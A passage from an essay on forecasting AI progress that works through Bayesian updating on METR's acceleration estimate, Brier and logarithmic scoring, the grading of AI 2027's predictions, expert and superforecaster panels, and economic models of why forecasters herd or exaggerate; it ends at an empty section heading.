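Suppose, with invented numbers, that a forecaster initially gave a large acceleration a 4% chance. If the acceleration were real, an assessment like METR's would report it half the time. If it were not, noisy benchmarks or unlucky analysis choices would still produce such a report a tenth of the time. Out of 1,000 cases, 40 have a real acceleration, and 20 of those produce the report. Of the other 960, 96 also produce it. The acceleration is therefore real in 20 of the 116 cases with a report, or about 17%.

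If the assessment finds nothing unusual, the forecaster should lower the probability from 4% to 2.3%, because only 20 of the other 884 cases have a real acceleration. This small but likely fall balances the large but unlikely rise, so the average is still 4%. Tadepalli calls the reactions to METR's report "suspiciously asymmetric". One way to test this is to ask people how much later they would have moved their dates if METR had found no acceleration. Anyone who answers "not at all" was not following the rule.

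Suppose SAR has a 90% chance of arriving by the end of 2027 if the acceleration is real, and a 25% chance if it isn't. With a 17% probability that the acceleration is real, the forecast for that date is 36%, up from 28% before the report. To reach 50%, the forecaster would need to think there was about a 38% chance that the acceleration is real. That would require the report to be 15 times as likely if the acceleration is real as if it isn't, rather than five times as likely, as in the example.

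The forecasters went above 50%, and several things could justify that. They might give METR's judgement more weight than it has in the example, since its staff saw the redacted evidence. They also had other evidence. A second report as strong as the first, with independent errors, would raise the 17% to 51%, though a second analysis of the same company's data would add much less. Or they might never have accepted the model's 4% as a starting point. Someone who started at 15% would reach 47% after the first report alone.

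Because of that last possibility, a forecaster should publish their own probability for a quantity like this as well as the model's. Otherwise readers can't tell whether a large change came from strong evidence or from a starting probability that nobody believed.

The yes-or-no calculation leaves out the size of an acceleration. Suppose a forecaster expected AI to make progress 1.2 times as fast and then reads an estimate of 1.7. The best new estimate lies between the two and depends on how uncertain each one is. For multipliers like these, the usual method is to average their logarithms, weighting each by 1 ÷ (uncertainty squared).

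| Uncertainty of the measurement | New estimate |
|---|---|
| Twice that of the forecaster's expectation | 1.3 |
| The same | 1.4 |
| Half that of the forecaster's expectation | 1.6 |

None of these reaches 1.7, so someone who adopts the measured value gives their earlier view no weight. That can be right, but it needs an argument. METR's estimate is also not very precise, with a range of 1.1 to 2.9.

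In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance of SAR in 2027 somewhat under 50%, which is close to the forecasters' view but a little more cautious. Mowshowitz agrees with the direction of the changes but worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline instead of one possibility.

### When a surprise counts against the model

A model can be sound even if something happens that it gave less than a 4% chance. A forecaster who tracks 25 quantities should expect about one surprise of that size, and rebuilding the model each time would be a mistake. But Kokotajlo had said in advance that he would check his model against data on the speed-up, so he can't dismiss this result as one odd result among many.

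Bayes' rule also applies to the model itself. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 20% chance that the equations are seriously wrong, and that an acceleration this large would have had a 30% chance if they were. If the acceleration were certain, the probability that the equations are wrong would rise to 65%. With a report as unreliable as the one in the example, it rises only to 32%. A forecaster in that position should start looking for a fault but keep using the model, giving it less weight and simpler methods more.

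The forecasters did roughly that. They considered changes to the model's parameters and structure, called the analysis highly preliminary, and published the simple extrapolations next to the filtered simulations. Their headline forecast is for some time in 2027, so they evidently did not simply adopt the filtered median of February.

Mowshowitz argues that people were surprised because they had not been paying attention. Six weeks before METR's report, Anthropic had published an estimate that its Claude Opus 5.5 model gave at least a 1.5-fold speed-up. Greenblatt, one of the best-informed outsiders, had expected only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year. On this view, anyone who changed their mind a lot in November had made a mistake earlier.

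That is partly fair, because an estimate from September should have moved forecasts in September, and a group that revises its forecasts every few months will let such evidence pile up. However, Anthropic's public statements had been hard to interpret. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of the company's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2", and a reader could reasonably have imagined a factor of 1.3. In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher, though it thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version.

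Half of the filtered simulations have SAR arriving by February 2027, so they can soon be tested. Suppose a forecaster gives equal weight to those simulations and to a slower model with only a 5% chance of SAR by the end of that month. If February passes without SAR, the weight on the filtered simulations should fall from 50% to 34%. But outsiders may not hear of SAR immediately. If there were only an even chance that the news would be public by then, hearing nothing would be weaker evidence, and the weight should fall only to 43%.

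## Scoring published forecasts

Nobody can fully score a forecast of the Automated Coder until the milestone arrives or the deadline passes, which is too late to help decide whose forecast to trust. Sarma and colleagues therefore recommend scoring forecasters on intermediate questions that resolve within six to 24 months, such as benchmark scores. The organisers of an earlier forecasting tournament, sponsored by the American intelligence research agency IARPA from 2011 to 2015, found people and methods that did much better than the baselines by tracking everyone's accuracy.

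### Scoring a probability

The Brier score is the square of the difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The logarithmic score is −ln(p), where p is the probability the forecaster gave to whatever actually happened. Under these definitions, lower scores are better.

In July 2025, for example, AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Superforecasters in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) had given that outcome a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

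| Penalty | Superforecasters (2.3%) | Experts (8.6%) |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score, given that AI succeeded | 0.95 | 0.84 |
| Brier score if AI had failed | 0.0005 | 0.007 |
| Logarithmic score, given that AI succeeded | 3.77 | 2.45 |
| Logarithmic score if AI had failed | 0.02 | 0.09 |

The experts did better on both scores, but the Brier score makes the two groups look fairly similar because it can't exceed 1. The logarithmic score has no upper limit, so someone who had said 0% would have had an infinite penalty. The difference between two logarithmic scores also gives the likelihood ratio used in Bayes' rule. Here the difference is 1.32, so the outcome was e^1.32 ≈ 3.7 times as likely on the experts' forecast as on the superforecasters'.

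Both are proper scoring rules, so forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe. Someone who believes an event has a 20% chance, and says so, expects a Brier score of 0.2 × 0.64 + 0.8 × 0.04 = 0.16. If they say 0% to sound decisive, or 40% to be cautious, they expect a worse score of 0.20.

A single event that fails to happen is only weak evidence against a 20% forecast. Suppose a rival had said 5%. One forecaster thought the outcome 80% likely and the other 95%, so it favours the rival by only 1.19 to one. Someone who trusted the two equally beforehand should now trust the rival 54% to 46%. The Brier scores, 0.04 and 0.0025, make the gap look much larger. If ten unrelated events of this kind all failed to happen, the evidence would favour the rival by 5.6 to one. If the single event had happened, it would have favoured the 20% forecaster by four to one.

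With enough questions, a grader can measure calibration and resolution separately, two skills that *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) describes as the components of the Brier score. Calibration means that about 20% of the events a forecaster rates at 20% happen. Resolution means giving higher probabilities to the events that happen than to the ones that don't. A forecaster who says 20% for each of 100 events, of which 20 happen, is perfectly calibrated but has no resolution, because every event got the same probability.

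Some mistakes in forecasts can be found before the questions resolve. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) reports a survey that the organisers ran after the tournament. The median superforecaster gave a 3.8% chance that world output would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2070, but a 3% chance that it would do so before 2100. Any year before 2070 is also before 2100, so the second probability should be at least as high as the first.

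For questions that won't resolve for decades, the organisers used reciprocal scoring, in which participants score well by predicting what other skilled forecasters will say. This gives them a reason to take such questions seriously now, but it can't reveal a mistake the whole group shares.

### The pace of progress

*AI 2027* is a single sequence of events without probabilities, so neither score applies to it. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) instead uses a "pace of progress" multiplier, which divides the speed of real change by the speed in the scenario. If a benchmark score rises from 40% to 60% in 12 months in the scenario but takes 16 months in reality, the pace is 12 ÷ 16 = 0.75. If the rise is still under way, the grader can look up when the scenario reached today's level. If the real score took 12 months to reach a level that the scenario reached in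 nine, the pace is also 0.75.

A pace converts easily into dates. The scenario has AI going from full automation of coding to superintelligence during 2027, a year that began about 21 months after publication. At a pace of 0.65, those 21 months become 32, so the takeoff runs from late 2027 to mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo then allowed for slower growth in computing power and staff, which moved the takeoff to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

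The multiplier doesn't test whether the team gave 2027 a sensible probability. The scenario described their modal year, so they should have expected events to unfold more slowly than it described. At a constant pace, Kokotajlo's April 2025 median for AGI (2028) implied a multiplier of roughly 0.8, and Lifland's (2031) implied about 0.4. A grade of 0.75 is therefore close to the pace Kokotajlo expected and much faster than the pace Lifland expected.

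### How *AI 2027* has done

In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo put overall progress at about 65% of the predicted pace. The measures behind that figure varied a lot.

| Measure | What the scenario predicted | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs | A rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| Revenue of the leading company | $18 billion a year | About $20 billion |
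| Valuation of the leading company | $500 billion in June 2025 | $500 billion in October 2025 |
| Computing power | Rapid growth | Mostly on pace, except perhaps the largest training run |
| AI's speed-up of software research (uplift) | A substantial rise during 2025 | Well behind |

Anyone grading a forecast has to decide which version to grade, because the choice can change the result. The time horizon was moving at 1.04 times the pace of a central run of the April 2025 model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the mistaken curve the team had published.

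The overall score also depended on how the predictions were averaged. Seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power, which was mostly on pace. Suppose those seven had scored 1.0 and the other eight, two in each of four categories, had scored 0.5. Averaging the 15 predictions would give 0.73, and averaging the five categories would give 0.6. In the actual grading, the average over predictions was 75% and the median 84%, while the averages over categories ranged from 58% to 66%. Lifland and Kokotajlo reasonably preferred the category averages because they are less uncertain about how much computing power there will be than about what AI will be able to do with it.

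The grade for uplift was only 17%. The blog Second Thoughts argued that uplift was the most important part of the forecast, and that the 65% mainly reflected benchmark scores and data centre construction. Kokotajlo replied that uplift had grown about as fast as the team expected, but from a lower starting point. The AI Futures Project explained that it wrote the scenario before METR published its study of how AI affected programmers' speed, and that its estimate for early 2025 was too high.

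An invented example shows how this can produce such a low grade. Suppose the forecasters estimated that AI was making research 1.2 times as fast and predicted that it would be 1.5 times as fast a year later. They now believe the true figures were 1.0 and 1.25. Uplift has covered 0.05 of the predicted 0.3 rise (17%) if measured from the old starting point, but 0.25 (83%) if measured from the new one. The 17% is a misleading measure of speed, but overestimating the starting point was a real error, and correcting it would by itself make the predicted milestone later.

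Later data raised the overall grade. In July, Lifland and Kokotajlo added a note putting it at about 75%, and in August Lifland and colleagues gave a range of 70–90%, depending on the metrics and how they are averaged. Some of the change came from dropping the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, which included the slow SWE-bench result, and the computing power predictions for late 2025, most of which had been on pace. At 75%, the Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027, and at 60% in early 2028. Kokotajlo therefore set his August forecast one month earlier than his model's.

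Revenue has moved furthest ahead of the scenario, which had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026. Todd puts Anthropic's annualized revenue that month at around $65 billion. The forecasters think their biggest error was on public concern about AI, which had not risen at all in the survey they had chosen to measure it. They suspect the survey was a poor measure, since AI seems much more prominent than it was a year ago.

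In November, uplift went from being the slowest measure to being five months ahead of the scenario, based on the 1.7-fold acceleration that Lifland and colleagues inferred. Nobody can observe uplift directly, so both results depend on estimates that could change again.

The team also graded the story, and thought most of the 2025 events were on pace. As predicted, AI agents were impressive but unreliable and struggled to win ordinary users. *Checking in on AI-2027*, by an outside reader, reached the same conclusion and suggested that the scenario might have underestimated how much people would use agents for software work. The leading company was at most two months ahead of its rivals, instead of the predicted three to nine. The predictions for mid-2026 were less accurate. The scenario had the Chinese government merging the country's AI projects, which apparently hasn't happened, and the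 leading company being secure against organised criminals, which Lifland and colleagues doubt.

Some of the most important claims can't be graded. A reader of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* pointed out that a predicted benchmark score is either right or wrong, but nobody can check a claim that a model "was aligned" until something goes badly wrong.

### What panels of forecasters expected

Several groups have made enough predictions about AI to show a pattern in their errors. The 2022 tournament had 169 participants, 80 of them superforecasters. On three language and mathematics benchmarks and the Olympiad, superforecasters assigned an average probability of 9.7% to the actual outcomes, while experts assigned 24.6%.

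AI Digest's *AI 2025 Forecasts* (2025) describes a survey that asked 421 people how far AI would get by the end of 2025. The survey was open from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025, and Epoch AI analysed the results. Respondents were mostly junior and expected more from AI than most people do. Half thought machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030.

The Forecasting Research Institute also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which asks computer scientists, economists, superforecasters and members of the public for forecasts every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) was its first full report. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* covers the fourth round. In that round, the experts' median forecast was that AI would score 14% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark,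 in 2026. AI reached 33% soon after the survey closed.

Todd joined the panel in August 2025 and has compared its forecasts and his own with later results. He also reports a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, whose median forecast for AI solving a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054.

| Forecast | Median or estimate | Outcome |
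|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench score, end of 2025 (AI Digest) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath, end of 2025 (AI Digest) | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified, end of 2025 (AI Digest) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld, a test of using a computer, end of 2025 (AI Digest) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench, a hacking test, end of 2025 (AI Digest) | 62% | 82% |
| Yearly revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, end of 2025 (AI Digest) | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
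| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem, end of 2025 (AI Digest) | 2% | 0.6% |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, 2026 (LEAP experts) | 14% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| FrontierMath, end of 2026 (Todd) | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| Yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 (LEAP superforecasters) | $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a famous open problem (AI researchers) | About 2054 | November 2026 |

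The last row refers to the Riemann hypothesis, which Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved with the company's AI. The researchers' median forecast was about 30 years, but the proof came in two. Scoring the forecast requires the probability they gave to a proof within two years, which the median alone doesn't provide. If they had assumed the same chance of a proof each year until one was found, a 30-year median would imply a 4–5% chance of a proof within two years.

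LEAP's experts did better than Todd. Aigazine's *LEAP Experts Forecast 18% of Work Hours AI-Assisted by 2030* reports that they gave a 20% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium problem by 2030. That forecast has a Brier score of 0.64. Todd's forecast of 7% by the end of 2027, which he calls "woefully off", scores 0.86.

The near-perfect 40% median for FrontierMath makes the forecasters look more accurate than they were, because it combines two groups who were wrong in opposite directions. Partway through the survey, OpenAI announced its o3 model and a jump on that benchmark from 2% to about 25%. Epoch AI found that the median before the announcement was around 30% too low and the median after it around 10% too high.

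Some respondents also gave 80% ranges. If they were well calibrated, about 80% of those ranges would contain the answer. The share was 87% for SWE-bench and RE-Bench, 70% for Cybench and 58% for revenue. These results are fairly good except for revenue. But the same surprise can affect all hundred people answering a question, so each percentage is closer to one test of calibration than to a hundred.

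They did less well on whether OpenAI would raise its official estimates of the risks from its models. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 30% for biological and similar weapons, and 65% for autonomy, and OpenAI raised all three. The average Brier score for these medians is 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% each time. A fourth question could not be scored because OpenAI dropped persuasion as a category.

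### Was nearly everyone too slow?

Todd concludes that almost everyone underestimated AI over the 18 months to October 2026. By his account, superforecasters and the public underestimated it most, AI experts did somewhat better, and only company leaders were mostly too optimistic. He thinks people would have done well to assume that anything a company leader predicted was six months away would take six to 18 months, meaning progress at between a third of the predicted pace and the full pace.

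He found two errors that made his forecasts too low. In early 2025 he didn't know whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often guessed halfway between the fast and slow trends, but the fast trend continued. He also treated benchmark scores as if they rose by a fixed number of points. When a score is low and growing by a constant factor, going from 10% to 20% takes no longer than going from 2% to 4%.

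LEAP's more recent forecasts had the same problem. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), panellists surveyed in April and May expected the best 80% time horizon at the end of 2026 to be 3 to 4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Mythos Preview.

But in Epoch AI's results, forecasters did not always underestimate progress. For 2025, people who already expected fast progress were about right on two of five benchmarks, too high on one and too low on two. They expected FrontierMath to reach 40% by the end of 2025. Several months later, Todd expected 32% by the end of 2026, an error that many ordinary respondents had avoided.

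Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* checked the 2016 survey of 352 AI researchers, which covered 32 milestones, against what had happened by 2023. It found that the researchers as a whole had got the pace "just right". Underestimation therefore seems specific to the period since 2024, when progress sped up, rather than a permanent bias that forecasters could correct by always moving their dates earlier.

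The misses in the table are also less independent than they look. A general acceleration raised the scores in mathematics, programming and hacking, and it probably raised revenue too. Someone who failed to foresee it would have been wrong on all of them, and it would be unfair to count that one large mistake as half a dozen.

The economy has changed more slowly. Todd and most other forecasters expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and there have been none. AI helped with 5.7% of work tasks at the end of 2025, compared with the 4% most had expected. Second Thoughts describes the companies' revenue as extraordinarily high for such a young technology, but very low for AI as capable as its benchmark scores suggest. Participants in the 2022 tournament were far too optimistic about green hydrogen and about capturing carbon dioxide from the air, which suggests that general pessimism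 about technology did not cause their errors on AI.

Some of the evidence is less favorable to company leaders than Todd's assessment. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) counts one success, the Olympiad gold medal, among five settled predictions. The four failures include Amodei's prediction that AI would write 90% of code and Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. This anonymous site collects the "loudest" predictions, which are likely to be the most extreme, so five of them can't establish a success rate.

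The evidence so far supports Todd on benchmarks, mathematics and revenue since early 2025, and on superforecasters in particular. He has not shown that people underestimated how fast AI would change the economy.

### Does accuracy on benchmarks show who is right about milestones?

In the 2022 tournament, the correlations between short-run accuracy and views on long-run risks were all close to zero. Superforecasters and experts scored almost the same on the 38 questions that had resolved, and as individuals neither group beat a rule that extended the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the median was still not clearly more accurate than the trend rule.

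Epoch AI compared respondents who expected AI to outdo people at every task by 2030 with those who expected it later. The first group made higher benchmark forecasts, but the two groups were about equally accurate. The group with longer timelines did slightly better, by a margin that could easily be chance.

One explanation is that people can agree about benchmark scores but disagree about what they mean. Epoch AI gives Lifland and Ege Erdil as an example. Erdil's timelines were decades longer than Lifland's, and an important reason was that he thought benchmark scores were a poor guide to how close AI was to doing real work. If Erdil had predicted every score correctly, that would have been no evidence for his timelines, and the same success by Lifland would not have refuted them.

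In mathematics, benchmark scores can be a poor guide to how well AI does on open problems. Models now solve nearly all of FrontierMath, whose problems have known answers. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) reports that AI, alone or with human help, had solved ten of a separate set of 49 open problems by the autumn, including one of the three that would count as a breakthrough. In *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), researchers gave five AI systems $300 for each of 68 open problems. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two, and the other systems solved none. Despite scoring above 90% on FrontierMath, AI was far from able to settle most open questions cheaply. But two out of 68 was not the limit of what AI could do, since the proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared within about two months.

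LEAP's panellists have raised their expectations only a little, even though AI keeps beating their benchmark forecasts. Among experts who answered in both mid-2025 and spring 2026, the average rating of AI's impact by 2040 rose from 7.86 to 8.06 on a ten-point scale. The experts' median date for AGI is 2050, and the superforecasters' is 2047. Those dates assume that AGI arrives by 2100, which the median panellist considers 80% likely. Without that assumption, the experts give AGI a 50% chance of arriving by the late 2050s.

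The panellists might be stubborn, or they might reasonably think that the benchmarks are weak evidence about AGI. Their definition is demanding, since the AI has to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful tasks, for no more than five times the cost of a person. The question also resolves on whether most of the panel agrees that AGI exists. Forecasts of a panel's opinion are easy to misreport as forecasts of the event itself, and the Forecasting Research Institute had to revise *Introducing LEAP* after readers objected to its treatment of a similar question.

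The most useful questions are those on which people with short and long timelines expect different answers. Second Thoughts argued that the two groups' predictions don't diverge much until very capable AI arrives. Lifland replied that there should be plenty of evidence before then, though people will have to look for it and interpret it carefully. Uplift is the obvious candidate, and the 2026 version of the survey, introduced in the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, covers it. Another candidate, from LEAP, is when AI will manage eight-hour software tasks with 80% success. LEAP's superforecasters expect this by 2028, its experts by 2030 and the public by 2037.

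More questions from the 2022 tournament will resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave that a 1% chance, and the five AI experts who answered gave it 9%. The result will favour the experts by nine to one if he has, and the superforecasters by less than 1.1 to one if he hasn't.

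## Why many forecasters avoid concrete near-term predictions

Many people name near dates for powerful AI, including company leaders in interviews, and 421 people gave AI Digest numerical forecasts of AI's progress a year ahead. Explicit forecasts for the next one to three years, with variables, ranges and a rule for combining them, seem much rarer. The AI Futures Project publishes them regularly, and Kwa's model covers the same years. A few other researchers, such as Greenblatt and Cotra, have given probabilities for near dates without a full model.

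Nobody seems to have counted explicit near-term AI forecasts, so the evidence that they are rare consists of examples. Anthropic's early-2027 prediction came without a probability. When Google DeepMind commissioned professional forecasts of dangerous AI capabilities in 2024, it published the probabilities and some points of disagreement, but no complete model. Companies and investment funds may have good models that they don't publish.

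The surveys show that people will give near-term numbers when someone else writes the questions and pools the answers. They may feel safer when their answer is one of many, or the hard part may have been working out what to ask.

### What a near date can cost

A concrete near-term prediction can make even a calibrated forecaster look wrong. If they give a milestone a 20% chance of arriving in 2027, more than in any other year, people will remember that they "said 2027", as they did with *AI 2027*. But there is an 80% chance that the milestone won't arrive that year. Saying "probably in the 2040s" is safer because nobody can check it until the forecaster has retired or moved to another field, and "soon" is too vague to ever check.

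The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who has studied expert forecasters since the 1980s, argues that people judge a forecast by which side of 50% its probability was on. If a forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain and the day stays dry, most people call the forecast a mistake. Phrases like "a serious possibility" avoid this because they can fit either outcome. Whom a forecaster answers to may also matter. In Tetlock's experiments on accountability, people who knew their audience's views tended to shift towards them, while people who had to justify their reasoning to an audience whose views they didn't know tended to think more self-critically.

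Whether a near date is worth naming depends on the reward for being right and the penalty for being wrong. If the forecaster thinks the date has probability p, naming it pays on average when

reward ÷ penalty > (1 − p) ÷ p.

A forecaster with a 20% chance of being right about a date gains on average from naming it only if the reward for being right is more than four times the penalty for being wrong, and at 5% it has to be more than 19 times. But if people forget failed predictions, the penalty is close to zero and almost any bold date is worth naming. People who think forecasters are too timid and people who think they are too reckless therefore disagree mainly about the size of the penalty, which probably varies between forecasters.

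Forecasters who publish their variables as well as a date are more likely to be visibly wrong. Suppose a perfectly calibrated forecaster publishes 80% ranges for six independent inputs. The chance that all six fall inside their ranges is 0.8⁶, or 26%, so about three times in four the forecaster will have at least one visible miss. Someone who gives only a date can miss only once. Critics can also find faults in a published model that they could not find in an intuition. titotal could review the *AI 2027* models so thoroughly because their developers had published the code.

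Some people avoid dates because they think nobody can predict AI. That is a respectable reason, but it applies more to distant dates than to near ones. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI*, a 2023 essay from a member of the forecasting group Samotsvety, quotes Tetlock's finding that the accuracy of expert predictions "declined toward chance five years out". It also cites a later study in which experts did reasonably well 25 years ahead, but on slow-moving questions in world politics. A forecaster worried only about accuracy should therefore be more willing to put numbers on 2028 than on 2045, while one worried about looking wrong would prefer the later date.

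### Shading towards what everyone thinks

Economists have studied these incentives among business forecasters and stock analysts, who make thousands of forecasts that others can check within about a year. There seems to be no comparable study of AI timelines, so applying these findings to AI means extrapolating from another field.

An honest forecaster combines public information with evidence that only they have, and gives more weight to whichever is more precise. Precision is 1 ÷ variance, so an estimate with half the typical error has four times the precision. In the model that Marinovic, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2011) describe in *Forecasters’ Objectives and Strategies*, the honest forecast is

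(ν × public estimate + τ × private estimate) ÷ (ν + τ),

where ν is the precision of the public estimate and τ is the precision of the private one.

Suppose public information points to 2032 for a milestone, the forecaster's private evidence points to 2028, and the two are equally precise. The honest forecast is 2030. An employer who trusts the forecaster can infer from that forecast that the private evidence pointed to 2028. But the forecaster expects the milestone in 2030, and so expects that evidence to look two years off when the milestone arrives. They would seem better informed if the employer thought their evidence had pointed to 2030, and to give that impression they would have to announce 2031.

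Shading a forecast works only while employers believe that forecasters are honest. *The strategy of professional forecasting* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2006) shows that once employers recognize the shading, forecasts become imprecise instead. Forecasters can still credibly say "earlier than most people think", but not how much earlier. If this also applies to AI forecasts, concern for reputation could make people speak vaguely even when they have a definite date in mind.

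The incentive to shade a forecast also depends on having a public estimate that people trust. If public information were worthless, an honest forecast would rest only on private evidence, and the forecaster would gain nothing by shading it. Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani tested the theory in a laboratory experiment in *Looking into Crystal Balls*. Some participants reported on an uncertain outcome, and others judged how well informed the reporters were. As the theory predicts, reporters told the truth more often when the outcome was more uncertain. Published medians for AGI run from the late 2020s to the 2050s, so the pressure to shade AGI forecasts may be weaker than it is for forecasts of next year's economic growth.

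Pressure to conform may still be strong within a particular workplace. Forecasters care most about what their own colleagues and employers think, and those people may agree with each other much more than the world does. Someone who expects AGI in 2040 but whose colleagues all expect it before 2030 could be tempted to publish an earlier date. Someone who expects it in 2030 but works in a sceptical university department could be tempted to publish a later one. Concern for reputation therefore doesn't always produce late dates. When Lifland shortened his timelines partly because he had spent time around people with shorter ones, he may have been learning from them, conforming to them or both.

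Scharfstein and Stein gave a different explanation of herding in 1990. In their model, as Marinovic and colleagues summarise it, two people make investment decisions one after the other, and both care only about seeming well informed. Well-informed people tend to receive similar evidence, because their evidence reflects the truth, while badly informed people receive noise. Agreeing with the first person therefore makes the second seem well informed. The second person copies the first and ignores their own evidence, so an observer who sees two matching decisions learns only what the first person knew.

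For AI timelines, this would mean that ten forecasts of the same date could contain little more information than one. An early, prominent forecast could also pull later ones towards it, whether or not it was good.

*Security Analysts' Career Concerns and Herding of Earnings Forecasts* (Hong, Kubik and Solomon, 2000) compared stock analysts' predictions of company earnings with what happened to the analysts' jobs. Inexperienced analysts were more likely than experienced ones to lose their jobs over inaccurate forecasts. The same was true of bold forecasts, meaning ones far from the consensus, even after allowing for accuracy. Consistent with this risk, inexperienced analysts stayed closer to the consensus than experienced analysts did, and they tended to publish later and revise more often.

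The penalty for boldness matters most here because it makes disagreeing with everyone risky for a junior analyst, even one with good evidence. A young AI researcher may face a similar penalty, perhaps a stronger one. An employer can check an analyst's accuracy on dozens of earnings reports, but a forecast of when the Automated Coder will arrive resolves only once, and until then the employer can see only whether the forecast is unusual.

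### Competing to be the one who was right

Forecasters who compete for a single prize have the opposite incentive. Their honest forecast gives them the best chance of winning, but shifting it slightly further from the public estimate hardly lowers that chance. The shift raises their expected winnings because fewer rivals will have made the same forecast and have to share the prize.

In the version with very many forecasters and one prize, Marinovic and colleagues show that the forecast settles at

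public estimate + α × (private estimate − public estimate), where α = [√(τ² + 4τν) − τ] ÷ 2ν.

The honest forecast has the same form, but with α = τ ÷ (τ + ν). The next table applies each incentive to a case where the public estimate is 2032 and private evidence points to 2028. Dates are counted from the start of the year.

| What the forecaster is trying to do | Private evidence as precise as public | Private evidence a third as precise |
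|---|---|---|
| Give an honest forecast | 2030 | 2031 |
| Look well informed to people who assume honesty | 2031 | Late 2031 |
| Win a contest | Mid-2029 | Spring 2030 |

The contest distorts the forecast more when the private evidence is weak. In the last column, an honest forecaster would give that evidence a weight of 25%, but a contestant gives it 43%. The model assumes symmetric uncertainty, which AI timelines don't have, so the direction of the distortion is more trustworthy than the exact dates.

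Forecasters can make different forecasts even if they all believe the same thing. Laster, Bennett and Geoum (1999), in *Rational Bias in Macroeconomic Forecasts*, built a model in which employers pay forecasters partly for accuracy and partly for the publicity of having been right. In the model, everyone forecasts the average outcome if only accuracy counts, but if only publicity counts, the share of forecasters naming each outcome matches the probability of that outcome.

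Suppose 100 forecasters agree that a milestone has a 20% chance of arriving in 2027 and a 5% chance of arriving in 2035, and that those who name the right year split the publicity equally. If all of them name 2027, each has a 20% chance of getting a hundredth of the publicity, an expected share of 0.2%. A forecaster who switches to 2035 has a 5% chance of getting all of it, an expected share of 5%. Forecasters keep switching until 20 name 2027, five name 2035, and the rest are spread over other years in proportion to each year's probability. Each then expects a 1% share. Readers would think the forecasters disagreed sharply, even though they all agree on the probabilities.

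To test the model, Laster and colleagues used 1,197 forecasts of American economic growth that 129 firms and other organisations gave the newsletter *Blue Chip Economic Indicators* between 1976 and 1995. The researchers expected independent forecasting firms to value publicity most, because it brings them clients, and industrial companies to value accuracy most, because they use the forecasts for planning. Independent firms' forecasts differed from the consensus by an average of 0.82 percentage points, compared with 0.37 for industrial companies. Banks were near the lower end of that range.

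The independent firms also had the largest errors. Among the 38 organisations with long enough records, only one beat the consensus over the whole period. Four beat it in the first half, but none of those four did so in the second.

The study is good evidence that forecasters' boldness is related to their type of employer, though employer type explained only about 10% of the variation. It is weaker evidence that publicity caused the difference, since independent firms may also use more unusual methods or attract more unusual people. These firms' growth forecasts strayed from the consensus without leaning high or low. The AI equivalent would be people competing for attention with very late dates as well as very early ones.

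Laster and colleagues also mention a simpler possibility, the "Rolodex hypothesis", named after the desktop card index in which journalists kept their contacts. A journalist who wants an optimist or a pessimist calls someone known for always being one. That forecaster gets publicity for holding an extreme view, whether or not it turns out to be right. People known for short or long AI timelines may be in this position, and would then lose invitations if they changed their minds.

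In 2010 Jerker Denrell and Christina Fang found that people who correctly predicted extreme outcomes tended to be worse forecasters overall, both in laboratory experiments and in the *Wall Street Journal*'s survey of economists. To see how this can happen, suppose a boom comes one year in 20. Ten forecasters out of 100 predict a boom every year, and the other 90 each predict one in a random 2% of years. When the boom comes, about 12 people will have predicted it, and ten of them will be the forecasters who predict one every year and are wrong 19 years in 20.

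If the Automated Coder arrives in 2027, some of the people who predicted it will have had good reasons, while others will have predicted every year that it would arrive the next. Telling them apart requires their earlier forecasts, including the failures. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI* quotes the writer Dan Luu's review of past futurists, which found that poor predictors often picked out a few successes to promote their next predictions.

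### Which incentive has won in practice

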